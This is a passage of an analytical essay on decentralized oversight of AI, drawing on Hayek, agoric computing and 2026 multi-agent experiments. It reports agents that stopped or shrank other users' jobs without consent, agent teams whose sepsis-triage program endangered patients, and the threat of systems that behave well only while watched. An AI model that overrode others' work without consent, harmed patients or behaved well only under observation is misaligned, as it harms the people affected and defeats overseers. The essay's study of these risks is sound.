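Hayek's argument is strong against letting a single AI system decide how everybody should live. It is much weaker against basic safety rules, such as a ban on AI systems that falsify their records, because Hayek favored general rules. Thierer's question about authority is still a good one, because a government could use safety as an excuse to control what people say or build.

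Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to stay safe and cooperative and also to help people live well, and they treat these as separate goals. They think people and communities should decide for themselves what living well means, so they propose polycentric governance, with "many legitimate centers of oversight" instead of a single chokepoint. The institutions they suggest include public constitutions for AI systems, independent audits and ways of settling disputes.

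This makes sense when a bad choice affects mainly the community that made it. One town can use an AI tutor that encourages debate while another uses one that emphasizes practice, and each can see the other's results. It is harder to apply to a system that can damage computers worldwide, because the most careless overseer then determines everyone's risk.

### Programs that pay rent

Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed a much more literal use of markets in 1988. They imagined computer systems in which programs own resources and sell services to one another. Programs bid for processor time and pay rent on the memory they occupy. A program keeps running if its services are useful enough to earn what it needs, and it loses its memory if it cannot pay.

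Nobody has to know what every program does. Suppose a translation program pays 3 cents an hour for memory and earns 5 cents from other programs. If a better translator appears and the old one's income falls to 2 cents, the system eventually deletes it, just as a bakery closes when it keeps losing money. For this to work, the system must prevent the equivalent of theft, where one program reads or alters another's data without permission.

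A market among AI programs would supply the prices that Mises said economic calculation requires, but those prices reflect only what the programs will pay for. If a program earns money by deceiving users, the market will keep it running. Someone outside the market still has to define theft and fraud and detect them.

### Agents that share without prices

Recent experiments show what can go wrong when AI agents share resources without such a market. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served all users with teams in which each user had their own agent. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that AI services charge for. Their jobs would have used more tokens than the budget allowed, in one case 288 million when the budget was 100 million.

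With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the single coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30% when they could send messages and 7% when they could not. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from 4 to 16, the share of agents that ever took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Agents built on some other companies' models instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually scored higher than runs without interference, so an overseer who looked only at the total score would have rewarded the interference.

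The agents had no prices to show which jobs mattered most, so the experiment does not test Miller and Drexler's proposal. Another part of the study suggests how much a common measure can help. Four agents were each trying to get a software fix into a release, but there was not enough time to test all the fixes. Agents working separately achieved about 80% of the possible value, compared with about 92% for the coordinator. When the researchers told every agent the release manager's order of priority and appointed a lead who dropped the fix ranked last, the teams reached 97%. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a lead.

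In that setting, dispersed agents mainly needed a shared ranking rather than a central mind to make every decision. This fits Hayek's account of prices quite well, except that a manager supplied the ranking, which in a market would have to come from what users were willing to pay. The result also rests on only five runs for each of three scenarios.

### Nobody's job

Dispersed oversight can also fail because each overseer leaves a problem to somebody else. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which can be fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500.

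No program could both catch nearly all the sepsis cases and keep the average cost within $1,000 a patient. In a test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 a patient on average. Staying within $1,000 would allow treatment for only 14 patients, which would miss at least half the cases. The researchers wanted to know whether a team of agents would make the same trade-off as a single agent built on the same model.

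The team had a manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's program, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and small for the remaining two. But more capable models did not consistently have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

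Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis program, to notice that it endangered patients, and to fix the problem once they had noticed it. Across the models, a single agent's program caught about 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team's. The gap fell to 4 points among runs in which agents had tested, noticed and fixed problems to the same extent, so these differences account for most of it. However, an AI model classified the runs, and the explanation held up less well for news articles.

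The researchers tried peer review, reviews focused on safety, a group chat, and telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety, but none of these reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one programmer the safety lead, with power to change anyone's code.

This is a problem for the simplest version of polycentric oversight, in which many overseers are supposed to catch what others miss. Laukkonen and colleagues want audits and defined roles, so their proposal might avoid it if each danger had an overseer with the authority to act. The study covered only Claude models that were trying to cooperate. Rival companies would have stronger reasons to expose each other's mistakes and to hide their own.

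### Many copies of one opinion

Competition helps a society learn partly because people try different things, but even thousands of AI systems may not. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 agents built on a GPT model each chose between two roads. The researchers added one sentence to a routing tip, warning that others might also follow the tip. The agents then crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone.

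Human participants increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups with 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. Two other model families also shifted in the same direction in response to the warning, but did not settle on one road.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a similar loss. Nine agents chose between two services, one able to finish six jobs and the other two. If all nine chose the larger service, they would finish six jobs and waste the smaller one. If each chose at random, with the best possible odds, they would finish an average of 7.4 of the eight possible jobs. The researchers gave agents random numbers to base their choices on, either the same number for everyone in a group or a different one for each agent. For two of the models, agents chose each service at nearly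 the same rate in both cases, but the number of jobs finished differed markedly.

In Hayek's example, tin users responded well to a shared price because replacing tin cost each of them a different amount. A thousand copies of one model that receive the same report are closer to a single large trader, so an overseer who counts AI systems can badly overestimate how many independent judgments there are.

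### Failures that people can learn from

Even if the competitors differ, competition improves results only if failures remove bad methods and leave enough behind for others to learn from. Cosmos Institute's *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI* argues that centralized projects run fewer experiments and lose more when they fail, because failure erases what they have learned. Kieffaber (2023), in *Spontaneous Disorder*, identifies conditions that Hayek took for granted when he trusted customs that had survived such competition: the competitors' existence must be at stake, nobody must be able to manipulate the contest, and it must unfold gradually over generations.

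AI companies may not meet these conditions. A government might rescue a large company that fails, which would soften its budget constraint. And if companies replace their models every few months, a harm that takes years to appear will not count against the model that caused it.

For competition to work, a failure must also destroy only the competitor responsible. Suppose 100 developers try different designs, and each independently has a 1% chance a year of a serious failure. If a failure bankrupts only the developer responsible, about one closes each year and the other 99 can study what went wrong. If a single failure would be a catastrophe for everyone, the chance of getting through a year without one is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 10 developers, it would be about 90%. Trying more designs makes competition more useful for discovery, but it also makes catastrophe more likely when one failure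 could harm everyone.

Trial and error suits an AI tutor or a translation program much better than it suits a system that could help someone build a weapon. Thierer and other supporters of experimentation are right that a ban prevents people from learning. But people learn from an accident only if they survive it, can tell what caused it, and can still change course. When these conditions don't hold, developers can sometimes create them by testing a system on simulated patients or on computers with no outside connection.

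### Are large models agents at all?

These comparisons mostly treat an AI system as something with aims, like a manager or a trader. Farrell and Shalizi call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They build on *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), which describes the models as a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated. On this view, a language model has more in common with a market or a bureaucracy than with a person.

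A price summarizes thousands of facts about tin, a census category summarizes people, and a language model summarizes an enormous body of text. Every summary leaves something out, and this can hurt some people more than others. In 19th-century Chicago, dealers sorted grain into grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators then mixed good grain with worse until the blend barely qualified for the better grade, and kept the difference in price. Farmers knew they were losing money but struggled to explain how.

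If Farrell and Shalizi are right, an overseer should worry less about a model's goals and more about what it leaves out. Statistical models do well on common cases at the expense of rare ones, and may handle an unusual case without any indication that it is unusual. A hospital using such a model would want to record errors separately for different groups of patients, and let doctors overrule the model when a patient doesn't fit the usual pattern. Forecasts based on a system's goal, like Yudkowsky's about Deep Blue, would often be useless.

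If they are wrong, these precautions would still be worthwhile but would miss the worst danger, which is a system with its own aims that behaves well only while people are watching. The overseer would then need to limit what the system could do and check it with tests it could not recognize as tests.

Farrell and Shalizi also point out that language models are not themselves optimizers, although training uses one to adjust them. That may be true of the model alone, but a system that drafts thousands of proofs and keeps those a checker accepts is searching and selecting. Markets have no intentions either, yet they still produce ways around badly written rules. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), a call for new research, describes widely used language models as social actors because they influence how others behave. A bureaucracy is also a social actor by that definition, so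 the label does not settle whether models have aims.

Repeated tests offer some evidence about a system's errors. Farrell and Shalizi cite a finding that models tend to become "hot messes" as they reason for longer, making inconsistent mistakes. A hospital could ask an AI system for the same surgery schedule 20 times. Comparing the schedules would expose most of the errors if the system left out a different patient each time, but it wouldn't reveal a delay that affected the same patient every time. That delay could come from a hidden aim or a gap in the data.
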